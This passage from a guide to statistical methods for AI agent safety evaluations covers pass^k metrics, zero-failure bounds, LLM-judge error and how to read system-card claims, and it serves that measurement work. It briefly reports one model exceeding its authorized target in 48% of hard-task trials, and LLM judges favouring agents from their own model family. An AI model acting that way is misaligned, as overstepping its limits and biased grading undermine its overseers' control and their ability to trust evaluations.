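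Pass^k is the right measure for a claim that an agent follows a rule, with a pass meaning that the agent did not break the rule. Under pass@5, a refund agent that made improper payments in four out of five conversations would still score a success. Pass@k is the right measure when success is the danger, as in a test of whether a model can build a working cyberattack, because an attacker needs only one success. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the general rule of choosing the measure whose definition of failure matches the deployment.

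The value of $k$ should also be based on the deployment. If customers typically contact the shop about a problem three times, pass^3 is a useful measure, whereas pass^100 will be near zero for most agents, which makes them hard to compare. The $k$ attempts must be separate conversations, because five branches from one calm opening would make an agent look more reliable than five new conversations would.

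Consistency by itself is a poor safety measure, because an agent that breaks a rule every time is perfectly consistent. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times per task on GAIA and on 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They score each task's consistency as $(2\hat p_t-1)^2$, where $\hat p_t$ is the share of its runs that succeeded, so a task that fails every time scores 1. A task that succeeds half the time at random has a true score of 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average. The study found only modest consistency in all the models. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues also keep safety out of their overall reliability score, since an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1%.

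### When no conversation fails

With no failures at all, the usual formulas break down. Every variance estimate is zero, and resampling gives an interval from 0% to 0%. The evaluator can instead ask how high the failure rate could be if a clean result still had a 5% chance of occurring. For $n$ independent conversations, this upper limit solves $(1-p)^n=0.05$, so

$$p_{\text{upper}}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

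If an agent has no failures in 300 conversations, the upper limit on its failure rate is therefore still about 1%. At that rate, an agent with 10,000 customers a day would break the rule about 100 times a day. After only ten conversations without a failure, the limit is 26%. Lowering it to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 conversations without a failure, and lowering it to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

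Branches from the same conversation provide less evidence than the same number of independent conversations. Suppose the 300 outcomes are ten branches from each of 30 conversations. If the first ten turns determine whether the agent fails, the test has only 30 independent outcomes, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 9.5%. If the outcomes within a conversation have a correlation of 0.3, a common approximation is to divide the sample size by $1+(10-1)\times0.3$, or 3.7. This gives the equivalent of about 81 independent outcomes and a limit of 3.6%.

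The same thing happens with 300 conversations from 30 scenarios when the claim covers new scenarios. The limit of about 1% does hold for the average rate over those 30 scenarios alone.

If no conversation fails, the outcomes don't vary, so the evaluator can't estimate how strongly they are correlated. The evaluator can use a correlation from an earlier test in which some conversations failed or, more cautiously, report the limit calculated from the number of conversations or scenarios.

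### Variation from the judge

The analysis so far assumes that each verdict correctly describes the conversation. This is close to true for the program in the refund test. But if the evaluator also has a language model judge whether the agent misled the customer, some of the apparent variation between conversations will come from the judge.

The evaluator can measure the judge's inconsistency by rescoring the same stored transcripts. If the lowest-level variance $v_b$ is 0.06 and the variance among five verdicts on the same transcript averages 0.02, the judge's inconsistency accounts for a third of $v_b$. The standard error already includes this part because each conversation received its own random verdict. Averaging five verdicts per transcript would reduce the judge's contribution, but the five verdicts would still count as one conversation.

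A judge's consistent tendency to be strict or lenient is harder to deal with because it shifts every verdict in the same direction, so running more conversations won't average it out. If the claim is meant to hold for other reasonable judges too, the variance needs another term, $v_j/J$, where $J$ is the number of judges and $v_j$ is the variance of the failure rates that different judges would report. Suppose those rates have a standard deviation of 3 points. With one judge, the design with 50 scenarios and 20 conversations each then has a standard error of 4.3 points, up from 3.0. Using 1,000 scenarios would reduce it only to 3.3.

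Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured how much judging contributes to the variance of the average score in a single-turn safety test. Three judges scored 141 responses from four models. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of that variance, and their disagreements over particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the judge's prompt and repeated scoring each contributed less than half a percent.

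In Messing's safety test and a second application, on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so the correct ones were two to three times as large. More data can make a confidence interval less likely to contain the target value. When Messing had one judge with one prompt score 2,000 matches between chatbots, the nominal 95% interval contained the target only 78% of the time, because it had narrowed around that judge's verdicts. The target was the average over three judges and five prompts, so these figures measure disagreement with that panel, not with the truth. Three judges are also very few for estimating a variance.

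Judges that agree with each other may all be wrong. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) argues that reliability statistics can't establish a judge's accuracy, and that measuring accuracy requires correct labels from another source. One judge in the paper accepted 10.4% of the elements that were missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 lines in the judge's checklist produced 25 of its 85 errors, so rewriting a few lines might help more than switching to a better judge.

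With labels from people, the evaluator can estimate the judge's sensitivity $Se$, the share of true failures it catches, and its specificity $Sp$, the share of true passes it recognises. The rate that the judge reports is then

$$\tilde p=Se\cdot p+(1-Sp)(1-p)$$

Suppose agents A and B actually mislead customers in 10% and 5% of conversations. A judge with a sensitivity (Se) of 90% and a specificity (Sp) of 95% on both agents would report 13.5% and 9.25%. Both figures are too high, but the order is right and the gap shrinks from 5 to 4.25 percentage points. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) proves that when a judge is equally accurate on both agents, its errors multiply the difference by $Se+Sp-1$, which is 0.85 here. If its accuracy differs between agents, its errors can reverse the result. For example, if the judge mistook B's long apologies for deception and its specificity on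 B were only 88%, it would report 15.9% for B and make the safer agent look worse.

Such uneven errors occur in practice. Podivilov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each judge the same contests between agents built on those two models. The judges picked different winners in 23% of comparisons. Each preferred the agent from its own family in 18% of all comparisons and the other agent in 5%. An evaluator comparing two agents should therefore have people check transcripts from both, and use a judge from a third model family where possible.

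### What system cards report

AI companies publish many of their safety results in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. The error bars in these cards don't all measure the same thing. Messing cites the GPT-5 card, in which OpenAI resampled the attempts on each problem and warned that this "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". Such an interval leaves out $v_s/S$, so it is right for claims about those problems but too narrow for broader claims. Messing advises readers to treat intervals from reruns alone as a lower bound on the uncertainty.

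Anthropic's summaries of multi-turn tests describe in words how each model compares with an earlier one. Anthropic writes that Claude Mythos 5.1 "performed about as well as Mythos 5", with some differences. It describes Claude Opus 5 as in line with Opus 4.8 in multi-turn behaviour, and reports fewer failed and borderline responses than Opus 4.8 in a new multi-turn test on election integrity.

These sentences make two kinds of claim, which need different statistics. "About as well" needs the equivalence test described earlier, with its bound fixed in advance, while "fewer failures" needs a paired difference with an interval that accounts for how many conversations came from each scenario. To rely on either claim, a reader needs to know the number of scenarios, the number of conversations per scenario and the source of the error bars, which should be in the detailed results. The system prompt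 also affects the results. Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions on claude.ai than over the API without a system prompt.

In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports results from a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. Even 20 independent runs per model would be enough to show that the rate had fallen. But 0 out of 20 is still compatible with a true rate of 14%, and 0 out of 1,000 with a rate of 0.3%, so how reassuring the 0% is depends on the number of runs. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution to its change log that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

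### A model results statement

The statement below reports an invented test of the refund agent with 50 scenarios and 20 conversations each.

> The refund agent (version 2.3, temperature 1, medium reasoning effort) broke the $100 rule in 200 of 1,000 conversations, or 20%. We drew 50 scenarios at random from the shop's 2026 complaint records and ran 20 independent conversations from each between November 9 and 13, 2026. We used no branching and did not search for failures. Resampling whole scenarios gives a 95% interval of 14% to 26% for new scenarios from the same records. For these 50 scenarios alone, the interval is 18% to 22%. The agent never failed in 12 of the 50 scenarios. The chance that five conversations from one scenario all pass (pass^5) is 49% on average. One model played the customer in all 1,000 conversations. When a second model played the customer in four conversations per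 scenario, the failure rate was 24%, a difference that could be due to chance. A program scored the final database. A person checked 100 randomly chosen transcripts and found no scoring errors, which is consistent with an error rate of up to 3%. Database faults spoiled 12 further conversations, which we replaced and kept in the log. The intervals do not cover changes to the agent, the simulated customer or the shop's mix of complaints.
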